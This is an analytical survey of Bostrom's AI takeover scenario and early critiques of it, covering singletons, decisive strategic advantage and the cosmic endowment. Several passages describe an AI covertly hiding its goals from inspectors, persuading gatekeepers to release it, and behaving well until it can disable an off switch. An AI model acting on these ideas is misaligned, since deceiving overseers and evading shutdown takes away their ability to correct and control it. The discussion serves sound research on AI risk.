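| Pre-criticality | People can build a seed AI, and nobody stops them or makes it reliably safe |
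| Recursive self-improvement | Improvements keep leading to further improvements; skill at AI design brings the other superpowers; no rival is close behind |
| Covert preparation | The AI wants power, hides this from people who can test and inspect it, and gathers resources without arousing suspicion |
| Overt implementation | The AI can defeat its opponents before they respond, and can then keep factories and power stations running without human workers |

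In the last phase, the AI must be able to survive without people. Bostrom supposes that it can build its own infrastructure with machines that work at the scale of molecules. Without such machines, an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who repair its power lines and make its chips. It would have to wait until robots could do that work before attacking, which would lengthen the covert phase and give people more time to notice.

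Bostrom's evidence that a confined AI could escape is thin. In an informal experiment that Yudkowsky reported, one person played the AI and had two hours to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to let it out, using only text. The AI player succeeded in three of five games, each against a different gatekeeper. The sample is small, and the players knew that no real AI would get out. Bostrom accepted that real gatekeepers might be more determined, but argued that a superintelligence might succeed where a person would fail.

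In another endnote, Bostrom also describes a weak point in concealment. An AI has no reason to hide anything until it first realizes that it should, so it cannot have hidden that realization beforehand. He thought it might quickly cover its tracks afterwards, and suggested a tripwire that operates continuously and a "flight recorder" that stores a complete trace of the system's activity. The trace helps only if people can recognize the realization in it.

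### A possible route or a forecast

Bostrom told readers not to fixate on the details of the scenario, which he called unknowable and "intended for illustration only". A superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could, so he treated a concrete scenario as a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently it could get what it wanted. Similarly, if an amateur finds a winning move in a chess position, a grandmaster should do at least as well. But a scenario establishes a lower bound only if every step in it would work.

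He also stipulated that the AI does not adopt a plan so stupid that people today can foresee its failure. This excludes many science fiction plots, but it doesn't guarantee that a good plan exists. In an endnote he allowed that an AI might rationally take a gamble that would probably fail, if it had no better option.

Showing how an AI could take over is different from forecasting that it will, partly because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose a route has eight requirements, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being met. The route then works about 17 percent of the time. Other routes would raise the AI's total chance, so faulting one step of one scenario does not refute the argument. But if every route shares four of the eight requirements, such as successful self-improvement and the absence of rivals, the total cannot exceed 41 percent, however many routes there are.

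Bostrom judged in the chapter that a superintelligence without intellectual peers or effective safety measures would likely end up rearranging the Earth's resources to suit its goals, by whatever means. He gave no probability for this forecast, which does not depend on the takeover scenario.

Readers often leave out the conditions Bostrom attached to the takeover scenario. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a diagram of the book's main argument, condenses chapter 6 into the premise that a seed superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control, with no mention of peers or safety measures. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, complained that people often mischaracterized Bostrom's ideas. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, inferred from the book's tone that Bostrom put the chance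 of a takeover at one half or more.

### Whether more intelligence brings more power

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) praised the first three chapters as the best survey of their subject he had seen. He objected to the rest, especially the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the review in 2015.

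Bostrom began chapter 6 by claiming that humans dominate the Earth because their brains have slightly more faculties than those of other animals. He argued that if a small difference made humans so powerful, a much greater intelligence should be extremely powerful. Davis replied that brains had grown far more in size and complexity before humans appeared, without any such effect. Bostrom expected a supercomputer to be to humans what humans are to mice. Davis asked what would happen if it were more like what an elephant is to a mouse, since an elephant's brain weighs roughly ten thousand times as much as a mouse's but elephants do not decide what happens to mice.

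An EA Forum post, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, replied that Davis had confused intelligence with brain size. This is only partly fair, because Davis wrote that nobody has a useful measure of intelligence across animals, and he was questioning an inference from brains to power that Bostrom had made first. The post's more useful suggestion is to split intelligence into resources, such as hardware, speed, knowledge and money, and abilities, such as hacking and strategizing, and to ask which resources lead to which abilities. This approach doesn't require a general law connecting intelligence with power.

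MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) similarly argued that Bostrom cares about intelligence only as the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future, so his superpowers are the kinds of intelligence that matter. On this definition, more intelligence brings more power almost automatically. The elephant is then no longer a counterexample, since its larger brain did not give it more of the relevant intelligence. Doubt remains, though, because a machine might become much better at programming without gaining much of that power.

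The same reply lists five questions on which it thinks the argument turns:

1. Will the first superintelligence probably come from AI systems that improve themselves?
2. How much of the improvement will come from a skill, such as programming, that makes further gains in the same skill easier?
3. Will the gains accelerate or repeatedly stall?
4. Will other skills improve as well, or lag far behind?
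5. How fast will all this happen?

These are better questions than whether intelligence is a single quantity, as Davis had also accused Bostrom of assuming. But they mostly concern the self-improvement phase, and answering all five would not settle whether the resulting system could defeat the rest of the world.

A member of the reading group wrote that mice need not worry much about elephants, but that the existence of elephants might suggest that men are around the corner. The commenter thus conceded that some large gains in intelligence bring little power and others bring a great deal. A forecaster would have to know which kind of gain a given AI had made, and the animal comparisons cannot settle that.

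MIRI's strongest reply is that AI could have a far larger advantage over humans than an elephant has over a mouse. A community of AI scientists whose only advantage was thinking a million times faster than humans, the speed in Yudkowsky's 2008 example, could do 250,000 years of thinking in three months.

Davis had already dismissed the importance of speed. He wrote that a machine can do anything that one ten times as fast can do, if people are willing to wait ten times as long. That is true of a calculation, but an opponent in a conflict does not wait. MIRI is right that saving time is the ability that should worry people. It also conceded that a discovery might require a new particle accelerator, in which case building it could take longer than thinking, and people would find the AI easier to monitor. Bostrom similarly conceded that a superintelligence without laboratory equipment would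 lose some of its advantage in biotechnology and nanotechnology. A million-fold speedup in thought would therefore make research at most a million times faster.

Smaller speedups support the takeover scenario less than their defenders suppose. The EA Forum post describes a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times as fast, and concludes that the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or the company sold it. With 100,000 employees, such a company would do the work of a million people, out of a world workforce of more than three billion. It would become very rich, but to outgrow everyone else it would need to reinvest for many years while keeping the potion secret.

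### Omnipotence and off switches

Davis also accused Bostrom of crediting a superintelligence with "virtual omnipotence", since it could supposedly outwit the united efforts of eight billion people. MIRI answered that human power has limits too, yet humans still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. The comparison shows that domination does not require omnipotence, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would dominate people, since chimpanzees have no armies or intelligence services and cannot switch humans off.

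Davis proposed to use that last difference. He wanted ordinary, well-understood programs to run the power grid and nuclear weapons, and he wanted every robot to contain a device that it could not reach and that would cut its power on a signal. The EA Forum post replied that an AI could behave well until it had found the switch, become too useful to turn off, or built a second AI without one. These replies assume that the AI can already prepare in secret. A switch would still be valuable against a system that might misbehave before it could hide its intentions.

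Davis also thought the social manipulation superpower could help make an AI safe. A master manipulator must understand what people consider moral, so its makers could tell it to do nothing that most of a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. MIRI objected that one can understand another person's motives without acquiring them, as successful swindlers do. Davis's instruction might work if the AI already wanted to obey it, but skill at reading people doesn't ensure that it would want to.

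### Brains or accumulated knowledge

The rival explanation of human power is culture. People inherit tools, techniques and institutions that no single person could have invented, and each generation adds to them. Bostrom accepts this mechanism and writes that greater intelligence lets humans pass on culture more efficiently, so that knowledge accumulates. He had already written in 2009 that every invention has to pass through a human mind, and that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops.

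One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* argued that general intelligence is not obviously what made humans better at passing on knowledge, and that the cause may have been something more specific, such as an improved ability to store and communicate information. Another listed candidates from the research literature: the abilities to use symbols, to process recursive structures such as nested sentences, and to share goals with others. If one of these was decisive, the human case is weak evidence about what a general increase in intelligence would do.

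A third commenter argued that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to modern humans with the internet. Human brains have changed little since then, so the enormous growth in human power must come almost entirely from accumulated knowledge and larger populations. Somebody objected that people with stone tools had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both can be true, because a certain kind of mind seems necessary for culture to accumulate at all, and once it does, most of the growth in power comes from the accumulation.

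One of MIRI's examples fits this account better than it fits Bostrom's. MIRI imagines sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and suggests that the traveller could become dominant. The traveller is no cleverer than the people of that time, and would win by using what other people produced over those thousand years.

The cultural explanation weakens the self-improvement phase more than the rest of the scenario. An isolated AI that rewrote its own code would reason better, but it would not automatically gain the results of experiments that nobody had done. Hanson gave much the same reason for ranking a mind's knowledge above its architecture.

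Machines could also be better than people at culture, so the explanation is less reassuring than it may look. The commenter who raised the objection pointed out that AIs may well have more bandwidth, better storage and better retrieval than people. Sotala had noted in 2012 that copies of a program could also pass skills directly to one another. A large population of such copies could add to its shared knowledge faster than humanity adds to its own, even if no copy was much more intelligent than a person. It would need laboratories, computers and contact with the world, which would make its progress harder to hide than that of a single program running in isolation.

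## From decisive advantage to a lasting singleton

A project with a decisive strategic advantage is able to dominate the world, but a singleton exists only once some agency governs the world. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a project with that advantage would choose to form a singleton. He thought that several things might dissuade a human organization from doing so, but that most of them would be less likely to dissuade a superintelligence.

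In the book, Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency" at the global level. In 2006 he had placed the agency at the highest level and listed its powers, such as preventing threats to its supremacy. He replaces that list with one defining characteristic, the ability to solve all major global coordination problems. His examples are much the same as in 2006, with "an alien overlord" added. An endnote allows for a singleton that restricts itself to enforcing a few treaties.

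A state that could defeat every army on Earth might still be unable to stop thousands of fishing fleets from emptying the oceans. It would have a decisive strategic advantage but would not meet Bostrom's requirements for a singleton. In the comments on Grace's post, diegocaleiro preferred a weaker standard taken from Bostrom's earlier papers. He thought a singleton might need only the ability to hold back harmful evolution, which would take much less power than outgrowing the world economy. Christiano replied that a singleton with such limited power would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would even mean.

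### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom calls the case "vaguely analogous" and says the country may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. In theory, it could have built bombs as fast as possible and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. It could also have traded its monopoly for a strong world government, a United Nations without vetoes that alone owned nuclear weapons and had the authority to stop anyone else from building them.

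Both ideas had supporters. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had long campaigned against war, seems to have argued for a few years that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear war to make it accept international control. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped create game theory, reportedly said that anyone willing to bomb the Russians tomorrow should be willing to bomb them today. Bostrom cautions that von Neumann may have said this to impress anti-communist hawks, and that nobody can know what he would have done if he had been in charge.

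The United States tried a version of the peaceful course in 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international agency would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that a great power caught cheating could not block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. The American nuclear monopoly was not enough to make him accept terms he disliked. As a commenter on *Superintelligence 8* pointed out, he rejected the plan before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

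Even if Stalin had agreed, the plan would not have created a singleton in the 2014 sense. States would have lost their vetoes on one subject but kept their armies, taxes and borders. The agency would have solved one major coordination problem, perhaps only temporarily.

American restraint in this case is also weak evidence about how the holder of a decisive advantage behaves, because the United States may never have had one. It had only about ten bombs in mid-1946, and it is doubtful that these would have been enough to conquer the Soviet Union.

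### A gamble for the world

One reason for restraint is that most people and governments get less from each additional unit of a resource than from the one before. Bostrom observes that few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state would not usually risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of a tenfold expansion. Both bets are fair, so an agent that valued each extra dollar or square mile equally would be indifferent to them and would accept either at slightly better odds.

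Suppose an agent could attack the rest of the world with a 50 percent chance of total control and a 50 percent chance of ruin. Let total control be worth 1 and ruin 0, so the gamble is worth 0.5. Whether holding back is worth more depends on how much the agent already has and how it values resources. The table compares three ways of valuing them, starting with an agent that holds 30 percent of the world's resources.

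| How the agent values resources | Value of keeping 30 percent | Value of the gamble | Attacks if it holds less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50 percent |
| By the square root of the amount | 0.55 | 0.50 | 25 percent |
| In proportion up to 10 percent, nothing beyond | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5 percent |

If each agent already holds 30 percent of the world, only the one that values resources in proportion to their amount attacks, because the other two already have most of the value they could get by winning. Diminishing returns deter only agents that have something to lose. A new AI that owned nothing and expected to be given nothing would take the gamble whichever of the three ways it valued resources, which is one reason Shulman wanted people to make AIs a credible offer.

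A project with a 50 percent chance of ruin does not clearly have a decisive strategic advantage. If the advantage is real and the project knows it, its chance of winning is close to 1. Even an agent that holds 30 percent of resources and values them by their square root will then attack, because it needs only a 55 percent chance of winning. Diminishing returns therefore explain restraint best when a leader doubts its own lead, as the United States had reason to do in 1946. They would do much less to restrain a leader that was sure of winning, unless it already had almost everything it wanted.

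Bostrom says only that AIs need not have diminishing returns, and that one without them might be more likely to take a risky course with some chance of world control. Engineers might try to build an AI that is easy to satisfy, as Shulman had suggested, and Bostrom's argument gives them a reason to do so without showing that they would fail.

### Rules, doubts and conspirators

People also make decisions without trying to maximize anything. Some "satisfice", accepting any option that is good enough. Others refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, or act as they think a president or a general should. Bostrom points out that an artificial agent might not decide in any of these ways.

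Some of these habits would protect people better than others if an AI did have them. A satisficing AI has no need to conquer the world once it has enough, but conquest may also be good enough, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer the peaceful option. An absolute prohibition on seizing power would be safer, if the AI's makers could define seizing power and make the prohibition last.

Uncertainty holds people back too. Revolutions often overthrow a government but fail to produce what their leaders promised, so people hesitate before an irreversible act that breaks established norms and has no precedent. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might see the likely results more clearly and hesitate less. Better foresight could also stop it from attacking, since it would sometimes see that it was going to lose. Foresight would make takeovers more common only where the prospects were better than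 a human leader would have thought.

Conspirators also risk being excluded by one another. Bostrom imagines a hundred people who could seize power. A majority of 60 could exclude the other 40, after which 35 of the 60 could exclude 25, and 20 of the 35 could exclude 15. If bare majorities kept doing this, only two people would remain. Each of the original hundred has a good reason to defend the existing rules, because almost all of them would eventually be excluded if the process started.

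A single AI with one set of goals would not have this problem. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that the problem may return if a group of people controls the AI, though he thinks new technology might let them make binding promises to one another. Without such promises, a company whose directors distrusted each other might hesitate to use an advantage that an AI acting for itself would use at once.

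The last restraint is the moral, economic, political and human cost of conquering the world, which Bostrom calls "almost unthinkably large" for a nuclear war, even during the American monopoly. The cost would be far smaller for a country that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, with no injuries and almost no damage. A country with an even greater lead might use an extremely effective advertising campaign to persuade most people elsewhere to support disarmament. Bostrom doubts there would be a cogent moral objection to this if the aim was to benefit everybody, for instance by creating a fair and representative world government.

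One objection is that propaganda good enough to persuade almost anyone would work whether or not the resulting government was fair, so the people it persuaded could not treat their own agreement as evidence that it was fair. Such propaganda resembles the mind control that Bostrom had earlier feared from a bad world government.

Bostrom concludes that a power with superintelligence and a "sufficiently large" strategic advantage would be more likely to form a singleton. Here, "sufficiently large" means more than decisive. A power whose lead is large enough to conquer the world may never use it if conquest would have terrible consequences. The lead has to be much larger before those consequences stop mattering.

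### Reasons to take control

Even without reasons for restraint, an agent still needs a reason to act. One is Omohundro's argument that resources help with almost any goal. In the discussion under Grace's post, Sebastian Hagen gave another, which applies even to an agent that cares only about other people. Such an agent might want to guarantee that nobody commits murder, tortures people on a large scale or destroys society, and keeping ultimate control would make this much easier. Another commenter, TRIZ-Ingenieur, doubted that an altruistic AI could keep control, because it would need strong egoistic traits to stay ahead of later AIs. He asked whether people would accept a friendly AI that went to war against a secret project. Hagen thought it could sabotage the project's hardware or contain the resulting AI without attacking anyone.

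An agent that wanted to hold back might also find that others would not let it. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* warns that several militaries can already deliver nuclear weapons, and that any that expected a rival to become capable of taking over the world would have an interest in destroying that rival first. Expecting a takeover would then be dangerous even if no takeover was possible. Zweibelson (2023), writing about the consequences for military organizations, describes a "singleton paradox" in which an AI singleton might end war, or might cause a catastrophic war between those who have one and those trying to build one.

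The second case is not yet a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because outsiders can still fight it. It describes the dangerous period after one side has taken the lead but before its rule is secure. If both sides expect this period to be short, the leader has less reason to wait and its rivals have less reason to negotiate. None of the restraints on Bostrom's list helps much here, because even a leader with no wish to rule may attack to avoid being attacked.

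### The wise-singleton sustainability threshold

In chapter 6, Bostrom defines the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if and only if it would enable a patient agent that understands existential risks (threats to humanity's entire future) to colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe, provided the agent faced no intelligent opposition or competition.

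A "wise" agent is patient and alert to such risks, so that it pays enough attention to the very long-term results of its actions. It need not be good, and a machine whose only goal was paperclips would be wise in this sense if it planned carefully for the next billion years. "Singleton" here means a political structure with no external opponents and enough internal coordination.

The sustainability threshold is higher than the level of capability needed for short-term survival. A species whose population is too small, for example, is likely to die out soon. A slightly more capable one may survive for a long time, but a plague or a volcanic eruption could still end it. Above the threshold, a wise singleton will almost certainly keep becoming more capable. Bostrom therefore expects only two long-term results, extinction or an astronomically high level of capability.

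Bostrom thinks the gap between short-term viability and sustainability may be rather small on a natural scale, such as the logarithm of the population a society could support. On that scale, the step from a thousand people to a million is as large as the step from a million to a billion.

### Why the threshold is low

Cognitive superpowers are defined by comparison with everyone else, while the threshold concerns what an agent could do without competitors. Intelligence amplification alone would be enough to reach the threshold, since it leads to the other superpowers. Bostrom argues that strategizing and social manipulation together could also be enough, because an agent with both could get others to provide the rest. Skill at technology research would lead to the necessary machines if the agent had some way to build the first ones.

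Such an agent also needs an actuator, a way to affect the physical world. Bostrom thinks a computer screen would be enough, since the agent could use it to send instructions to a human accomplice. This fits awkwardly with the definition, which assumes that the agent has no intelligent opposition. People who can read the screen could also object to the instructions, so the example works only if some people help the agent and none oppose it.

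Bostrom argues that no superpower is strictly necessary, because present-day humanity already has the required capabilities and lacks only unity and wisdom. A patient singleton could postpone synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence while it improved its education, information technology and collective decision-making. It could then study its options thoroughly before taking any dangerous step. It would have time to do this because natural threats are small over the relevant period. If they carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century, a singleton that spent 10,000 years preparing would face a total risk of about 1 percent.

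He suggests that humans may even have passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, when they had stone axes, bone tools and fire, and perhaps already had an excellent chance of surviving to the present. In an endnote, he adds that a wise singleton of that time could in principle have understood evolution and slowly raised its collective intelligence by selective breeding. He admits that the claim is somewhat odd, because no singleton could realistically have formed then.

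Humans' survival is poor evidence that their chances were excellent, because people today would observe the same history whether their ancestors' chance of surviving had been 99 percent or 5 percent. Bostrom gave the same reason in 2002 for caution about the course of evolution.

### The size of the prize

If such an agent colonized the accessible universe, it would control what Bostrom calls the cosmic endowment. It could launch von Neumann probes, which travel between stars and copy themselves using local material. The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the number of stars the probes could settle depends on their speed. Bostrom estimates 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at half the speed of light and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99 percent of it.

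The next step is to work out how much computing each star could power. A shell of solar collectors around a star like the Sun would capture about 10²⁶ watts. At room temperature, physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.5 × 10⁴⁶ erasures a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10⁴⁷ operations. A typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, or 32 billion years. The total is then

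10²⁰ stars × 10⁴⁷ operations a second × 10¹⁸ seconds = 10⁸⁵ operations

Emulating a human brain might take 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a life of a hundred years, or about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, would take about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations. Dividing 10⁸⁵ operations by this gives roughly 3 × 10⁵⁷ lives. Bostrom rounds the operations per life down to 10²⁷ and gets 10⁵⁸ lives, about three times as many.

Other assumptions affect the total more than the rounding does. At half the speed of light, the agent would reach about 33 times fewer stars. If each operation in the emulation erased a thousand bits instead of one, the number of lives would be a thousand times smaller. Bostrom describes 10⁸⁵ as a minimum, because colder or reversible computers could do more with the same energy. That minimum applies only if the civilization settles every star it can reach, and he assumes that no alien civilization is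 in the way.

Readers who do not think digital minds can be conscious can use his estimate for biological people. If a tenth of the reachable stars have a habitable planet, and each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, about 10³⁵ century-long lives are possible. That figure assumes travel at 99 percent of the speed of light, and it falls to about 6 × 10³³ at half the speed of light. Artificial habitats in space might raise the total to 10⁴³.

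These numbers change the gamble for an agent that values every star equally. If it would keep one star by cooperating and could win 2 × 10²⁰ by attacking, it should attack at any odds better than 1 in 2 × 10²⁰. But the same agent would also be extremely patient. Raising its chance of success by one percentage point would be worth 2 × 10¹⁸ stars, so it would wait thousands of years for that gain if no rival was likely to appear. An agent that discounted future benefits by 1 percent a year would value a star it reached in a thousand years at only about 1/21,000 as much as one it had now, so the size of the endowment would hardly affect its choice.

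### What the threshold assumes

If humanity passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, it has not formed a singleton in all the time since. Passing the threshold is therefore no sign that a singleton is likely. The threshold describes what an agent could achieve once it had defeated or absorbed all its rivals, and a decisive strategic advantage is still one of the main ways that might happen.

Chapter 6 ends by claiming that a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage could form a "stable singleton". The threshold does not support the word "stable", because the definition already includes internal coordination. Bostrom has to support stability with other arguments, such as his claim that an AI's modules need not have goals of their own. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* thought he had overlooked that several personalities could run on the same hardware and might restrain each other,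 as graphite moderates a nuclear reactor. Another replied that this would be fragile, since each personality might have an incentive to steal the others' time and a self-improving AI could rewrite itself to remove the conflict.

A singleton unsure of its own future might also choose not to develop every technology it could. In the notes to chapter 7, Bostrom describes a world government that avoids technologies that would make rebellion easier or its own collapse more dangerous. This might be wise, but the government would grow more slowly and might never settle other star systems. The prediction that a wise singleton above the threshold will almost certainly keep gaining capability therefore assumes that it does not have to fear rebellion.

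JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that some disasters could destroy a civilization spread across a galaxy, such as self-replicating machines or vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. With enough independent settlements, one of them would almost inevitably cause such a disaster unless an extremely effective system of government prevented it. If a billion settlements each had a one in a billion chance of causing one in a given century, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 percent.

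This is an argument for having a singleton, but it also shows how much the singleton would have to do. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a central government could not respond to a distant settlement in time. It would have to build its rules into every settlement before the ships left. Bostrom proposes something similar for the probes, whose software each parent would check several times and protect with error-correcting codes. That would prevent random copying errors, but a settlement could still learn something new and deliberately change its goals.

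If the probes did keep their original values, the expansion of the universe would eventually carry their settlements too far apart ever to communicate again. Under the 2006 definition, agencies that cannot affect one another are separate singletons. Even the most successful singleton would therefore become many singletons, and whether they agreed would depend entirely on the values the first one had given its probes.

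## Reviews and rebuttals, 2014 to 2016

The first critics of *Superintelligence* paid little attention to distant galaxies. They argued about whether one AI could take over the Earth, and different critics attacked different parts of the case:

- Speed: machine intelligence rises quickly once it reaches roughly human level.
- Lead: one project ends up far ahead of all the others.
- Power: that lead is enough to dominate the world.
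- Motive: the AI, or whoever controls it, wants to use the lead.
- Method: how Bostrom reasons about the danger, and what he recommends doing about it.

Christiano used his ten-thousandfold estimate to dispute that one project would gain a decisive lead, and Davis used his example of elephants to dispute that greater intelligence would bring power. Most other critics questioned the lead, the AI's motives or the method of argument.

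### One project against everyone else's software

In July 2014 Hanson reviewed the book in a post on Overcoming Bias called *I Still Don't Get Foom*. He had read a few dozen other reviews and found his main objection in only two, both on Goodreads.

As in 2008, he accepted that machines could greatly speed up the whole economy. He rejected what he called a "local explosion", in which a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that at first usually loses to one person with ordinary tools, but within weeks can take over the world.

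This time Hanson applied his case to one of Bostrom's graphs, which shows a system's ability rising past two flat lines, one for a person with present-day tools and one for present-day humanity combined. Those tools include all the software on sale, so the lines stay flat only if everyone else's software hardly improves while the project building the system grows. He asked how a small project could improve software faster than the rest of the world combined, when everyone else was already trying as hard as they could.

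He did not think feedback answered the question, because better software helps everyone who has it to write more. Suppose a project starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's software capability, and everyone else's capability doubles every year. If slightly stronger feedback lets the project double every eleven months, it needs about 146 years to catch up with the rest of the world. It could widen the gap in growth rates by keeping its discoveries secret, but then it would lose the revenue from selling them.

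Hanson thought a mind is good at many things because it has thousands of good modules, or specialized skills. In his view, a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could not produce nearly enough innovation to improve that many. Specializing in learning would not help, he thought, because the project would have to become better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and would involve iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

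The idea of separate modules now looks weak. Large language models learn many skills through one general training method, and they tend to improve at many tasks at once when developers add data and computing power. One project does seem able to improve intelligence broadly, but rival companies can improve it in the same way, and the short leads that Epoch AI measured suggest that they do. Hanson may have been wrong about how minds improve but right that no project gets far ahead.

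A commenter objected that some of the largest changes come from a new idea about existing resources. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in his hospital by making doctors wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean reorganized world trade by shipping goods in standard boxes. These cases show that a big effect does not always need thousands of inventions, but they do not show that the innovator keeps the gains. Other shipping lines adopted containers too, and McLean's company never controlled world trade.

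In a note added that November, Hanson wrote that Bostrom gives no argument for expecting an explosion and assumes that the reader finds one likely enough to study. This is too harsh, because Bostrom does argue that effort will rise near human level and that recalcitrance may fall. But that argument is about how fast a system improves, and it doesn't answer Hanson's question of why everyone else's systems would fail to improve at a similar rate.

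Hanson made one exception, for brain emulation. He could see how it might bring a sudden gain, because an emulation that almost works is not very useful, so most of the value might arrive at once. In 2008 he had also expected emulations to come before hand-written AI.

Hanson has kept to the same view since. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks that most innovation consists of many small steps and that academic progress, measured by citations, does not come in large lumps in any field. In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he also argues from firms, which he regards as superintelligences that already exist and improve only slowly. The comparison is imperfect because a company cannot copy its best employee.

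### Doubts that do not excuse inaction

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*. He cited Hanson as one reason why Bostrom's argument for a rapid takeover "hardly settles the issue", and gave two more. One was that Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that a technology progresses faster when people spend more on it. If she is right, a rush of money and talent near the crossover might achieve less than Bostrom expected.

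The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave the other reason. He thought AI research might one day hit a wall because the complexity of some problems grows exponentially, and that the same wall might explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent. Computers would then be about as smart as people but have quick access to much more knowledge, which people might also have by that time. Even if such a wall limited how clever one machine could become, it would not limit how many copies a company could run, the route to power that Muehlhauser and Salamon had described.

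Brundage still recommended the book strongly. He thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis", the view that nobody needs to take the risks of future AI seriously today. To do that, Bostrom only had to show that a takeover is possible and that preparing for one could take a long time. So Brundage could doubt that one project would outrun the rest and still want researchers to work on the problem.

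Brundage was less impressed by the policy chapters. He agreed with Bostrom that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but found little guidance on which technologies to slow or how. Bostrom also wants AI projects to collaborate, but doesn't explain how competing companies could be induced to invest in one another. This omission also matters for the forecast, because in a passage that Hanson quotes, Bostrom expects a singleton if there is no extensive collaboration before the takeoff. Anyone who wants to avoid a singleton therefore needs to know how to bring that collaboration about.

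### Machines without motives

The philosopher John Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* together with a book by Luciano Floridi in the 9 October 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. Searle was famous for the "Chinese room", a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions without understanding the language. He concluded from it that computers manipulate symbols but do not know what the symbols mean.

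In the review, Searle argued that a person who adds 2 and 2 is really computing, whether or not anyone is watching, while a pocket calculator only goes through electrical states that people interpret as addition. In his view, however powerful a computer becomes, its computing depends on someone to interpret it, so it has "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognized, but denied that superintelligent computers could set out to do so because of their own beliefs and desires.

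John Searle considered the objection that only behaviour matters, and accepted it for computers that fly planes or win at chess. But he wrote that anyone who fears a machine with malicious motives must think the malice is real, which he held to be impossible without consciousness.

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, argued against Searle that a self-driving car can kill people whether or not it is conscious, and that a computer running the world economy could do far more damage. Hibbard listed several dangers that involve no malice. A machine might delude itself about what it observes, or alter people so that they approve of its actions. It might have the drives that Omohundro described, or people competing with one another might use it carelessly. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a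 general answer to critics, makes a similar point. The worry is that machines might wipe out humanity as a side effect of something else, without ever "waking up" and wanting to.

This reply works against Searle's argument because Bostrom's scenario needs only a system that reliably chooses actions leading to some result, which is how Omohundro had defined an intelligent system. The scenario doesn't require malice or consciousness, just as a heat-seeking missile needs no feelings about the aircraft it follows.

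Searle's best passage compares the brain with the heart. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, but an artificial heart does, even though it contains no muscle. He argued that an artificial brain would likewise have to duplicate what a real brain does, not just simulate it. The comparison holds for consciousness if consciousness resembles pumping, but it does not hold for much of what a takeover would require. A simulated chess player wins real games, and a plan for breaking into a bank's computers works just as well if whatever wrote it did not understand it.

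New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) dismisses the calculator argument as something like a quibble over words. It takes the heart passage seriously because that passage raises the question of how much of the brain's biochemistry a machine would need. If a machine would need a great deal of it, machines might be remarkably clever and still never match people at everything. Bostrom would have to answer that objection, which concerns the machine's power, whereas Searle's own argument was about its motives.

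Other replies corrected smaller points. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) objects that Searle portrays Bostrom as predicting intelligent computers "soon". Bostrom had given human-level machines a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, with a real possibility that they would come much earlier or much later. Häggström's *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* disputes that the Chinese room is a reason to dismiss the danger.

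In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 discussion on the EA Forum, someone asked whether Bostrom had replied to Searle, and none of the answers mentioned a reply. One participant pointed out that Searle supports his conclusion by comparing a human mind with a spell-checker, and that this comparison shows little about all possible computer systems.

Floridi, the other author under review, did write to The New York Review of Books. He agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know anything, but he thought the pressing question was what those systems could achieve as people rebuilt the world around them. So one can accept Searle's premise without sharing his lack of concern. If Searle is right about consciousness, a takeover would also be worse in one respect, because a world of machines without people would be the "uninhabited society" that Bostrom described in 2004, however much the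 machines produced.

### Goals that are possible and goals that are likely

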